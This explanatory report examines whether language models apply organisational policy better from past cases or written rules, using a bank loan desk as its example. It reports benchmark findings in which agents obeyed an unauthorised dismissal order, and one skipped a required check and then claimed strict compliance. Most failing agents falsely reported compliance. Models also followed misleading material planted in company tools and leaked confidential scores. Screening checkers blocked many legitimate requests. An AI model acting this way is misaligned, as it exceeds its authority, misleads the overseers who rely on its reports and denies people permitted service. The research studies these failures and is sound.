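Borderline examples are past cases, and the bank could guide the model mainly with such cases instead of rules. In several experiments, models given past cases agreed with past decisions much more often than models given written guidelines. But the cases usually contained information that the guidelines lacked, so much of the gain may have come from that information rather than from the format.

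### What a past case adds

A rule names only the facts that count, whereas a past case includes all its recorded facts and an outcome, although nobody has marked which facts led to that outcome. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), an article on what AI alignment can learn from law, Nicholas Caputo calls these facts a "reservoir of context". Suppose the loan desk has a question about applicants who are still on probation in a new job. If the old files record probation, an officer can check how the desk treated such applicants, but a summary of weights would no longer contain that detail.

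Cases also show roughly where a limit is. For people in new jobs, the desk's limit is probably between the 36 months it approved and the 60 it refused, even if no officer ever chose a number.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a court follows a precedent because the earlier case and the new one are the same, and argues by analogy because they are only similar. Deciding what makes two cases the same is hard, since no two share every fact. If a court finds a relevant difference, it can "distinguish" the precedent, leaving it in force but not applying it to the new case.

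Legal theorists disagree about what constrains the later court. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin argue that a precedent binds only through the rule the earlier court laid down. If that rule was "refuse loans longer than four years to anyone with less than a year in the job", it also covers an applicant with a guarantor, and an officer who approves that loan has changed the rule. This account doesn't fit a loan archive well, because the officers recorded outcomes but no rules.

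Stevens (2016), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, rejects rule-based theories as untenable and contrasts them with theories based on analogy. In these, the officer compares the two applicants directly and asks whether whatever justified refusing the earlier applicant also applies to the new one.

John Horty's *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) treats a precedent as a constraint on how later decision-makers may rank reasons. Let $A$ be the facts against the loan that the officer relied on, and $F$ all the facts in its favour. By refusing, the officer ranked $A$ above $F$. A new application has facts against it, $A'$, and facts in its favour, $F'$. The desk must refuse again if

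$$A \subseteq A' \quad\text{and}\quad F' \subseteq F,$$

that is, if the new application has all the weaknesses that decided the old case and no new strengths. A guarantor would be a new strength, so the desk could distinguish the old case and approve the loan without contradicting itself.

### How case law grounding works

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025; first circulated in 2023) presents a three-step procedure for people and language models to make decisions using precedent: retrieve similar past cases, judge whether each one applies, and derive the decision from those that do.

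For retrieval, an embedding model converts each case into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Software then ranks the past cases by their distance from the new one. Suppose a homeowner who has been in their job for nine months applies for €10,000 over 60 months. Repayments would take 26% of their income, and they have missed no payments. The table shows the five nearest cases, with invented distances. All five applicants had low repayments and no missed payments.

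| File | Distance | Loan and applicant | Decision | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | €10,000, 60 months; 9 years in job, homeowner | Approved | No |
| B | 0.09 | €9,000, 60 months; 8 months in job, tenant | Refused | Yes |
| C | 0.10 | €10,500, 36 months; 10 months in job, homeowner | Approved | No |
| D | 0.13 | €12,000, 72 months; 6 months in job, homeowner | Refused | Yes |
| E | 0.15 | €8,000, 54 months; 11 months in job, homeowner | Approved | Yes |

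File A comes first because its text is almost identical to the new application, except that it has "years" instead of "months". In the second step, the language model processes the new case with one past case at a time and labels the past case "relevant" or "not relevant". Here it rules out A because of the long time in the job and C because of the short term.

In the third step, software takes the most common decision among the selected cases, without using a language model. B and D were refused and E was approved, so the bank refuses the loan. Counting all five cases would have led to approval. If there is a tie, the software follows the closest selected case. If the model selects nothing, the software follows the closest retrieved case, which here would be A, the least suitable of the five.

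The vote settles the conflict between D and E but doesn't explain why their outcomes differ. If we treat each fact as only present or absent, the two cases have the same strengths and weaknesses but opposite outcomes, so on Horty's account they impose contradictory constraints. An officer would want to know what was different about E.

Chen and Zhang's prompt also shows the model the past decision when the model judges whether a case is relevant. A model that already leans towards refusal could therefore select mostly past refusals, which would then support that leaning. A bank could prevent this by hiding the decisions until the model has selected the cases.

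### Results for moderators and raters

Chen and Zhang tested the procedure on two tasks. The moderation task was to reproduce moderators' decisions to keep or remove comments in three communities on Reddit, a discussion site. The other was to match the average toxicity rating, from 1 to 5, that one of two groups of people had given a post. Both groups had seen toxic posts before, but only one had been the target of any.

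Participants and the model also made decisions using written guidelines, which were either the communities' published rules or a list adapted from the instructions for the toxicity ratings. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate their decisions were with case law grounding than with these guidelines.

| Group | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
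| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Raters never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Raters targeted before | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains are large, but some rest on very few cases. In the human study, 95 participants each judged a batch of ten cases. The result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch, and the result for r/Games comes from two. Chen and Zhang suspect that moderators' leniency in ambiguous cases on r/AmItheAsshole, where people discuss personal conflicts, left less for precedents to clarify.

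Chen and Zhang's model results also come from OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo-preview, which is several generations behind current models, with text-embedding-3-large used for retrieval. A newer model might make better use of the written guidelines or be better at judging which cases apply.

Retrieving more cases generally improved accuracy, which levelled off at three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten for r/Games. With only one or three cases, accuracy was erratic. In the loan example, retrieving one case would return only file A, and the bank would approve the loan even if the model rejected A as irrelevant.

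People who had 15 relevant examples in front of them mostly did no better than people with guidelines, unless a mechanical vote made the final decision. After marking the relevant cases, participants also gave a decision of their own, which didn't have to follow the vote. In four of the five groups, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions with guidelines. In the fifth, r/AmItheAsshole, they were 20 points more accurate. Chen and Zhang didn't test free decisions with the language model because they could not fit all the precedents into its context.

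### Information or format?

The comparison gave the cases a considerable advantage. They came from the same labelled data as the test, so they showed what these moderators and raters had decided, whereas the guidelines were not derived from those decisions. In effect, the test measured agreement with the policy as practised, which the cases showed, rather than the policy as stated in the guidelines.

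The advantage of past cases is clearest for toxicity. Both groups of raters got the same list of guidelines, so the list could not convey any difference between them. It also couldn't show what a particular group rates a 3 rather than a 4, whereas past ratings show this directly. A fairer comparison would have used guidelines that someone wrote after studying the past cases.

A simple check is to take a vote among all the nearest cases, without the language model. If this does almost as well as the full procedure, most of the benefit comes from just having similar labelled cases. Chen and Zhang plot the vote's accuracy for each group, but they don't report figures for it or test whether selecting relevant cases improves on it.

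Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, had language models sort sentences from party manifestos, reports of protests, and reports of political violence in Pakistan into categories. The models received the researchers' written codebook, 8 to 20 similar texts with their correct categories, or both. The table shows the F1 scores for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. F1 combines the share of a category's texts that the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that category. A perfect score is 1.

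| Text in the context | Manifestos | Protests | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category names only | 0.443 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Codebook | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Similar cases | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| Codebook and similar cases | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |

Showing the model similar cases worked better than giving it the codebook on all three tasks, and adding the codebook to the cases never helped noticeably. But on the manifesto and violence tasks, where the cases made the most difference, a plain vote among the same retrieved texts achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement. A bank should therefore try the vote before anything more elaborate. If the vote matches the desk's decisions nearly as well, the language model adds little beyond its ability to read the files.

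### Closer comparisons

A fair test would give the same model the same past decisions as retrieved cases, as rules extracted from them, and as both. It would keep the answer options the same and the amount of text similar across all three, and test the model on new decisions. Recent studies each meet some of these conditions.

*Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (Honda, Murakami and Zhang, 2025) comes closest to comparing cases and rules drawn from the same records, and it found little difference between them. GPT-4.1 answered 91.0% of new questions correctly when given between 100 and 150 solved examples of a task, which took about 42,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 then condensed the examples into a written summary. It scored 90.0% with the summary and two examples to show the format, about 2,000 tokens in all, and 89.1% with the eight most similar examples for each question,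 which took slightly more text.

The tasks were eight reasoning puzzles, so a summary could state a method for finding the right answer. A loan desk's habits may be harder to summarise. The summary did consistently worse than the full set of examples on only one task, where the right answer was sometimes that a pronoun was ambiguous. With the summary, the model used common sense to pick a meaning instead. Honda and colleagues suspect that models have trouble extracting rules that override common sense, and an organisation's distinctive habits may be rules of that kind. The fault was easy to find in the summary, however. After the team removed the passage that encouraged the model to use general knowledge and added an instruction not to use it, accuracy on that task rose from 87.0% to 89.7%.

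Too many examples can lower a model's performance. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), performance rose with the number of examples, peaked and then declined, dropping sharply beyond 900. Stronger models may handle more, but the loan desk has 12,000 files and would still have to choose which to include.

*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) shows that fixed answer options are important. It tested Jev and Laya, two systems that read text as a language model does but return a choice or a probability instead of prose. One task was to find which community rule, if any, a Reddit comment broke. Half of the comments broke none, so always answering "no rule" would score 50%. Jev scored 48.4% when choosing from all the rules, and 53.6% when it was also given five precedents.

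With precedents alone, Jev scored higher still, at 58.3%, but much of the increase came from clearing comments more often. It could choose only "no rule" or a rule that appeared in the retrieved cases, and it identified the right rule for 26.5% of the violations, compared with 43.9% when it had both rules and precedents.

With the answer options held constant, adding precedents to the rules improved Jev's accuracy by 5 to 22 points across three tests, one of which used Facebook's hate-speech policy. Laya's accuracy changed by −1 to +9 points. Precedents therefore help some systems, but an organisation can't count on them to help every one.

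Good written instructions can also work about as well as past cases. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared giving models detailed policy instructions with giving them past moderation decisions as examples in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), using posts from the social network Bluesky. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with the best choice of examples. Only 27 of the posts were harmful, so catching one more would move the score by about 0.02, and the difference is too small to favour either method.

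Majumdar and colleagues labelled the posts themselves using Bluesky's categories, so the written policy probably described their decisions well. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) similarly found that models performed substantially better on every dataset when given the guidelines that human annotators had used. The loan desk's outdated rulebook would help a model less.

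Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, found only limited evidence that examples convey tacit knowledge better than definitions and explanations do. They measured how well one language model could pass about 1,200 concepts on to another. Some concepts, such as a comedian's voice, were hard to pass on through definitions and explanations, and the team had expected examples to work better for these. People agreed with one another fairly well about many of these concepts, so the weak result may be due more to current models than to examples as such.

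### What cases cost

Past decisions contain mistakes, and a model that relies on them can repeat those mistakes. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly past decisions influence models. They gave models written policies on refunds and claims, a borderline request, and three nearly identical past cases. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a video game after three hours of play, although the policy guaranteed refunds only below two hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved this request in none of six attempts when the past cases had been denied, and in all six when the team changed only those recorded decisions to approval.

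Across 65 requests, the same change raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points. The increase was only about 9 points when the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A wrong decision in the archive therefore does the most harm to applicants who closely resemble the person it concerned.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the team left out the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 percentage points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, possibly because three hours of play looks worse beside three customers who all played for less than two. The effect was about as large for requests that human annotators would have approved, so it wasn't simply a correction towards the right answer. At the loan desk, a few excellent past applicants in the context could make an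 ordinary one look weak. Case law grounding may be less exposed to this effect, since its model compares the new case with one past case at a time and software makes the final decision.

Yao and colleagues also tried having a model decide each retrieved case again before showing it. When a quarter of the stored decisions were reversed at random, the reversed records shifted new decisions by about 18 points in the wrong direction. Checking the records reduced the shift to less than 10 points but missed the team's target on their main measure. This remedy has a serious drawback for the loan bank, because a model that checked the €9,000 refusal against the rulebook would "correct" it to an approval and erase the habit that the bank wanted to preserve.

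Some past decisions were right at the time but no longer count. Courts can overrule a precedent or stop giving it weight. Lamond (2006) explains in *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* that a case loses all force as an analogy if the later court finds its rationale unconvincing. Software that retrieves cases by similarity doesn't judge whether they still count, so somebody has to maintain the archive. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system in which each sufficiently similar past case counts as one vote. When the policy changes, the operator relabels the stored cases and leaves the models as they are. At the bank, every policy change would mean going through old files to find those the desk would now decide differently.

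A case that looks similar can still mislead a model, as file A did. Mishra and colleagues found that random examples lowered F1 in all twelve comparisons, so poorly chosen cases can be worse than none. Loan files consist mostly of numbers and categories, so a bank could calculate how similar two files are directly from their cues, giving the most weight to the cues that mattered most in past decisions. A difference between nine months and nine years in a job would then count heavily.

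Using past cases also raises more privacy concerns than using rules. Unlike a rule about long loans, a past case describes a real applicant's income, debts and job, and the bank would send it to the model's provider again whenever a similar application arrived. Even with names removed, the remaining details may identify someone in a small town. The model might also mention the earlier applicant in its explanation to the new one. In the European Union, the bank would have to check whether data protection law allows it to reuse old applications this way.

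Cases also take more computing than a short list of rules. Majumdar and colleagues found that the best method of using examples took over six times as long as instructions on open models, and roughly tripled the cost and time on the leading commercial ones. Case law grounding makes a separate request to the model for every retrieved case. With 15 cases for each of the loan desk's 1,200 annual applications, that is 18,000 requests a year. A bank can afford a request for every case, but a large social network might not be able to.

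Past cases are harder to review in advance than written rules, because a compliance officer can't read 12,000 files to find out how the system will treat the next applicant. After a decision, however, the officer can look at the precedents behind it and challenge any that don't fit. Chen and Zhang consider this an advantage over a general rule that readers can interpret differently.

### Combining rules and cases

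Putting all the rules and cases into one prompt isn't necessarily the best way to combine them. Jev gained from having both, but the models that Mishra and colleagues tested mostly did not. It makes more sense to use each for the parts of a policy it suits.

For the loan desk, ordinary software can check the 35% limit and the record of missed payments, because those rules leave little to interpret. The habit about long loans and new jobs can go into the prompt as a rule extracted from the archive. Cases are most useful for terms such as "stable employment". The bank could attach a few examples to that phrase, including the nurse on her third one-year contract, with a decision the credit manager has approved. If staff write or anonymise these examples, they avoid most of the privacy problem and keep the text short enough to review. But fixed examples aren't chosen to match each application,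 as retrieved cases are, so the bank may still want to search the archive when an application resembles none of them.

The bank can also apply the rules and the past cases separately and compare the answers. If the extracted rules support approval and similar cases support refusal, an officer should decide, and the disagreement may reveal a consideration missing from the rules. Chen and Zhang note that communities already use cases both to settle ambiguous situations and to write better rules.

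When an organisation gives a model both rules and cases, the two need to change together. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of their categories and found that models followed the new definitions far more often when the examples matched them. If the bank lowers its limit to 30% of income, any old approval at 33% left in the archive contradicts the new rule.

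## How reliably do models obey an organisation's written policy?

A policy prompt with consistent rules and cases is useful only if the model obeys it. A model can fail to follow a clear rule for four reasons, all of which could occur at the loan desk.

A model may break a written rule because it doesn't notice it. If a bank pastes its whole lending manual into the context and the rule limiting repayments to 35% of income is on page 40, the model may approve an applicant whose repayments would take 38%. It may also misread the rule, for example by leaving the new loan out of the total repayments and calculating 31%. A request can outweigh a rule, for example when an applicant who missed a payment last month attaches a letter in which a branch manager promises approval. The rule may also conflict with the model's training. If the manual applies the limit whatever the loan is for, a model whose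 developer trained it to protect people's welfare may still approve someone at 36% who needs urgent dental treatment.

Each cause leads to a wrong approval, but the remedies differ. To find out which one applies, the bank can make one change at a time and run the file several times with each. It can move the rule to the top of the prompt, supply the ratio already calculated, remove the letter, or replace the dental treatment with a holiday. If a change reliably turns the approval into a refusal, it points to the cause.

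### Long prompts and many rules

Models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number of instructions grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Jaroslawicz and colleagues gave 20 models between 10 and 500 rules at once, each requiring a particular keyword in the answer. The strongest models performed steadily up to a certain number of rules and then declined more sharply.

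How well models follow instructions depends on more than the number of rules. According to *Instruction Capacity* (2026), they also do worse when the input or the answer is longer, when they have a second task to do at the same time, and as a conversation goes on. A rule's place in the list also matters. Many older tests could not separate these influences, because the tasks with more instructions were also more complicated. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) dealt with this by adding instructions to the same task and having a program check whether the model followed each one.

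Complete compliance declines partly because each added rule is another chance to fail. If a model follows each rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, it follows all $n$ rules with probability $p^n$. At 99% per rule, the probability of following every rule is 82% for 20 rules and 37% for 100. Mistakes are not independent in practice, so these figures are rough.

The bank also can't infer from the experiments how long its manual can be. Every keyword rule applies to every answer, but only a few lending rules apply to any one application, so the model's main difficulty may be finding those few.

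### Agents that work under a company policy

It is harder for a model to obey a written policy when it also has to look things up and take action. The best-known tests of this are τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy and uses tools to read or change company records. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025). τ²-bench adds technical support for a telecoms company, where the customer has to carry out some of the steps.

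An agent passes a τ²-bench task only if the final records are right and the conversation meets certain written conditions (*PolicyGuide*, 2026). It can still get the right result in the wrong way, for example by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, so *CXBench* (2026) grades the process separately. *Compiled Policy Enforcement* (2026), a blog post about a system for enforcing such policies, reports that Claude Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged only 48% compliance with the policy on the airline and retail tasks.

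In τ-bench, all tasks in a domain share one policy, which is only a few pages long. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies, covering finance, insurance, logistics, medical billing and human resources. Each task has its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages, with altered limits and responsibilities, so an agent can't rely on a version it has seen before. The requests are ordinary, such as dealing with today's emails according to the handbook. Programs check an average of 12.7 conditions per task, including that the agent has done nothing the handbook forbids.

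An agent passes only if it meets every condition. In the July 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 passed 36.2% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol 23.5%, both at their highest reasoning settings. Grok 4.5 passed 15.8%, Kimi K3 11.9% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 11.2%. This strict grading understates how much of the work the agents do correctly. If conditions were independent, an agent that met each one 92% of the time would pass only about 36% of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate rose from 21.9% to roughly 46% when the team allowed one failed condition. But the failed condition was often an important control, such as an approval that the agent should have obtained first.

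In some of the failed attempts, models clearly followed a request instead of a rule. In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was not one of them ordered a dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt the team examined. In one of these, it had searched for an authorisation from the two people and found none.

A model can also find the right rule and the right facts but then misread them. One handbook required a manager's approval for items above $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found that a junior analyst seemed to have approved their own $7,500 item, then mistook the analyst for the finance controller and cleared it. In a medical task, the handbook required the model to stop if a laboratory report was too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash never opened the report, which was one day too old. It submitted the request to the insurer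 and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

More reasoning helped only some models. The highest reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate by 3 percentage points, made no difference to GPT-5.5, and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points. In nearly all failed attempts, the agent confidently stated in its final report that it had complied with the policy, so a loan officer who reviews only the model's summary would miss many of these mistakes.

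A newer test suggests that violations remain common in current models. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) covers 19 models in simulated company work. Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 26 of its 120 runs, or 22%. Across all models, the most common violation was following misleading material that the researchers planted in the company's tools. Every model did this at least once, for a total of 266 runs. In another 249 runs, models gave sensitive information to the wrong audience. For example, twelve models told a customer the company's internal score for how likely that customer was to leave.

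Direct actions against the policy were much rarer, occurring in 13 runs by five models. The other violations may be the more relevant warning for a bank, because applicants supply much of the model's input.

### Allowed and forbidden requests

A model's score also depends heavily on whether the policy tells it to help or to refuse. In *Compass*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with chatbots for eight invented organisations, including a bank, a hospital group and a city government. Each chatbot's prompt listed topics it could discuss and topics it had to refuse. For instance, the bank's chatbot could explain the bank's products but not give investment advice.

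Language models wrote and checked the 5,920 test requests. Some were plainly allowed or forbidden. Others were allowed but looked forbidden, such as an alarming description of a colleague's chest pain followed by a question about which hospital entrance the ambulance should use. The rest were forbidden requests in disguise, for example posed as a hypothetical case or hidden in a long story. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores among the seven main models.

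| Request | Number | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 384 | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Allowed, but looks forbidden | 2,177 | 79.7% | 96.6% |
| Plainly forbidden | 516 | 13.0% | 39.6% |
| Forbidden, but disguised | 2,843 | 3.3% | 20.5% |

The range of 13% to 40% is for plainly forbidden requests, although the paper's abstract attributes it to adversarial ones. Results for disguised requests were even worse. GPT-5 scored highest on both kinds of allowed request and lowest on both kinds of forbidden request. The team ran it with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at another setting. All seven models are now at least a generation old.

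Models score higher on allowed requests than on forbidden ones partly because chatbots answer questions by default, so a model that ignored the policy would still answer most allowed questions acceptably. It needs the policy only when it should refuse. Choi and colleagues also suggest that developers train models to refuse things that are harmful everywhere, and that this training doesn't carry over to an organisation's own prohibitions on otherwise harmless things, such as mentioning a rival car maker.

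Larger models in the same family did better on allowed requests but hardly any better on disguised forbidden ones. Fine-tuning helped much more. The team fine-tuned two small models on 4,121 compliant answers from seven of the organisations and tested them on the eighth, a telecoms company. The models' scores on disguised forbidden requests rose from 0% to between 60% and 62%. This suggests that models can learn to obey unfamiliar prohibitions, although the evidence comes from only two small models and one test organisation.

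The low scores overstate how often the chatbots broke the policy, because a chatbot scored on a forbidden request only if it refused and also kept to the policy in what it said. For example, if a customer asks how a car compares with a Japanese rival and the chatbot describes only its own company's car, it has avoided discussing the rival but does not score, because it has not refused. In a breakdown of the answers to plainly forbidden requests, 63% neither refused nor broke the policy, and about 11% broke it. For disguised requests, about 25% of answers broke it.

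Choi and colleagues interpret the missing refusals as a failure to recognise forbidden requests, which is plausible for many of them. But elsewhere they sort all the unsuccessful answers to disguised requests into three kinds of violation, although the breakdown shows no violation in most of those answers. The share of answers with violations is therefore a better guide to the harm an organisation should expect.

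A loan decision is simpler to grade, because the model either approves or refuses. The bank should still measure accuracy separately for applications that should be approved and those that should be refused, because a model that approves almost everyone can still have high overall accuracy. The most informative test cases are otherwise strong applications that break a single rule, such as one from a high earner with savings who missed a payment last month.

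### Policies that conflict with a model's training

A bank can sometimes make a rule more prominent or explain it better. That may not help if the model's training pulls strongly the other way. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gives a formal description of this limit. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that an organisation can bring a model to give by changing its prompt or workflow but not its parameters:

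$$\mathcal{F}(x)=\{\,p : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)\le \kappa(x)\,\}$$

Here $x$ is the situation, $p_0$ is the model's probability distribution over recommendations under a neutral prompt, and $p$ is its distribution under another prompt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far $p$ is from $p_0$, and $\kappa(x)$ is the largest divergence a prompt can produce. That limit depends mainly on the developer's training.

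Suppose the model can recommend A or B, and recommends B with probability $p_0$ under the neutral prompt. To make A the more likely recommendation, a prompt has to push the probability of B below one half. This is possible only if

$$\kappa(x)\ge -\ln\!\left(2\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}\right).$$

A stronger initial preference is harder to reverse. The required movement is 0.51 if the model starts at 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%.

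Park tested four models on 20 business decisions, each with two options. Option A was more profitable and was legal or at least defensible. Option B was the one a developer's safety training would favour, such as stopping food production when contamination is rising but still legal. Each model answered 50 times under a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: demands from shareholders, a threat of bankruptcy, and news that competitors had chosen A. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured B, or been evenly split, chose A more than half the time under pressure.

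| Model | Decisions with B chosen at least half the time, neutral prompt | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two versions of Llama have the same architecture, so the difference comes from the later training. That stage also teaches a model to follow instructions and answer questions, so the training on values alone may not have caused the difference. The version without the later training was also close to guessing. In the ten decisions that counted, it chose B only 58% of the time on average, so a slight change could produce a reversal.

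One of the decisions concerned a credit-scoring model that predicted repayment well but disadvantaged people from regions where few had been able to borrow in the past. The company could use the model as it was or adjust it and lose some accuracy. GPT-5 mini always chose the adjustment under the neutral prompt, but only 14% of the time when the company faced bankruptcy. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the adjustment every time under every prompt. An organisation's choice of model supplier can therefore determine which policies it is able to apply.

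Training can also affect decisions that the organisation's policy doesn't cover. In a second study, Park had both versions of Llama rank five groups by priority in general business decisions. Before the training, shareholders came first in 69% of the rankings and customers in 8%. Afterwards, shareholders came first in 28% and customers in 42%. The rankings remained about as uneven across the groups as before.

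Park concludes that better prompts cannot solve this problem and that an organisation whose policy lies outside the set must accept the model's preference, change supplier or leave the decision to people. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, because their deliberately simple prompts described pressure on the company but never included a written policy that required option A. A model that keeps its preference when a prompt describes shareholder pressure could still follow an explicit rule, as GPT-4o often did in the reversed-preference test by Findeis and colleagues.

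Park also never measures $\kappa(x)$ directly, so the feasible set is mainly a way to describe the results. The practical advice is still sound. A bank should test a model on the parts of its policy most likely to conflict with the model's training, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model. Sometimes a model's failure to follow the policy will be welcome, as with the protected attributes in the credit study. If the bank is sure that its rule is lawful and right but the model doesn't apply it, the bank could instead train an open model itself.

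### Fewer rules and clear priorities

The obvious remedy for a long prompt is to include only the rules that matter for the case. For a consumer loan application, for example, software could leave out the mortgage chapter. The results on instruction counts support this approach only indirectly. Choi and colleagues tested retrieval, but they used it to add background documents to the prompt and kept all the rules. The average score on disguised forbidden requests fell slightly, from 12.4% to 10.8%, so adding text to the prompt is not in itself a remedy.

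Retrieval software may leave out a rule that the case needs. In the handbooks that Panavas and colleagues used, a procedure in one chapter could depend on an authority defined in another. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) notes that most tests of policy compliance use requests based on a single rule, whereas a real request may involve several. The bank can reduce this risk by always including its strict limits and retrieving only the more specialised rules.

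The bank could also shorten the prompt by training the policy into the model. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) did this with the open model Qwen3-32B, which cut its input on τ-bench by 34.8% and slightly improved its results. However, the bank could then no longer change a rule by editing one line.

A statement of priority is meant to help when a request conflicts with a rule. The loan prompt could state that the lending rules take precedence over anything in the application, and that only the credit manager can authorise an exception. It should also state which rule prevails if two conflict. Adding this takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence that it is enough. The handbook in the dismissal case named the only two people who could give the order, and GPT-5.5 still obeyed someone else. Choi and colleagues also tried telling chatbots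 to refuse forbidden requests immediately. GPT-5's score on plainly forbidden requests went from 13.0% to 12.2%, and on disguised ones from 3.3% to 3.9%.

### Checking against the policy in a separate step

A second model can check each request or decision against the policy. Choi and colleagues had the small model GPT-4.1 Nano screen every request before it reached the chatbot. The table shows the effect on GPT-5's scores.

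| Request | GPT-5 alone | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly allowed | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| Allowed, but looks forbidden | 96.6% | 37.2% |
| Plainly forbidden | 13.0% | 96.7% |
| Forbidden, but disguised | 3.3% | 54.2% |

Screening solved most of the problem with plainly forbidden requests, but it also blocked many legitimate ones that looked suspicious. Another screening model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 85% of the disguised requests but let through only 28% of the harmless requests that resembled them. Gemma 3 4B let through 61% of the harmless requests but caught only 14% of the disguised ones, so the bank would have to decide which kind of mistake is worse.

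A checker can catch far more improper requests if the bank's instructions list what is permitted rather than what is forbidden. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a checker with a list of forbidden things caught 14.5% of requests outside an agent's job. With a list of permitted tasks, it caught 83.3%, and after revisions to the list, 93.5%. A bank can list a loan assistant's proper tasks on half a page, but it can't list everything the assistant should not do.

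Checking models also make mistakes on fairly short policies. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) tested agents that control physical equipment such as locks. The agents carried out an average of 25% of unauthorised requests when the prompt contained all seven conditions of a policy. Adding a separate checking model reduced this to 18%, but the result depended heavily on the model used. Two of the six checking models allowed more than 40% of unauthorised requests, and another rejected 40% of legitimate ones.

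A model that checks loan decisions should therefore assess individual rules rather than whether an application "complies with the policy" as a whole. It could receive the application, the proposed decision and one rule at a time, and state which fact meets or breaks that rule. *Scaling Policy Compliance Assessment with Policy Reasoning Traces* reports that worked examples of this kind of step-by-step reasoning improve models' assessments. The checker should not see the first model's explanation, because a confident claim of compliance might bias its assessment.

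### Strict conditions in ordinary code

Software can enforce some rules without relying on a model's judgment. The model proposes an action, and a program checks it against coded conditions before it is carried out. If the action breaks a condition, the program blocks it and returns the reason, so the model can try something else. *Compiled Policy Enforcement* reports that one such system, PCAS, raised average compliance on the τ²-bench airline and retail tasks from 48% to 93%. Despite the blocks, the agents also completed 1.7 to 2.9 times as many tasks successfully.

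Such a program could enforce the loan desk's repayment limit and its rule on missed payments. Neither the length of the prompt nor a letter from a branch manager would affect the result. Panavas and colleagues also recommend enforcing strict controls outside the model for now.

Someone still has to translate the policy into rules correctly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turned parts of three τ²-bench policies into 45 formal rules covering 43 tools. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, but two of the final rules were still stricter than the original policy. The rules covered only the parts of the policies that a program could enforce by checking the agent's use of tools.

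Code also depends on its inputs. If a language model reads an applicant's payslip and enters gross income instead of net, the program will apply the 35% limit to the wrong number. The bank can take income from a verified field if it has one, or otherwise have an officer confirm the figure. A program can also hold every long loan to someone in a new job until an officer has reviewed it. The model or an officer must still apply terms such as "stable employment".

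## What do models do when a rule does not fit the case?

A model can also follow a rule when it would be better not to. Suppose an applicant missed one loan payment last spring because their bank had cancelled a standing order by mistake, and paid three days later. The loan desk must refuse the application under its rulebook. Many officers would approve the loan anyway, because this missed payment doesn't suggest that the applicant fails to repay debts. In the main experiment on cases of this kind, models refused to make exceptions far more often than people did.

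### Why no rulebook covers every case

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained part of the problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but an electric toy car may or may not be one. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words have a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. He argued that lawmakers can't remove the fringe because they can't foresee every combination of facts, so they also haven't decided what they would want in the cases they didn't foresee. For example, nobody has to weigh the park's quiet against children's enjoyment until somebody brings a toy car.

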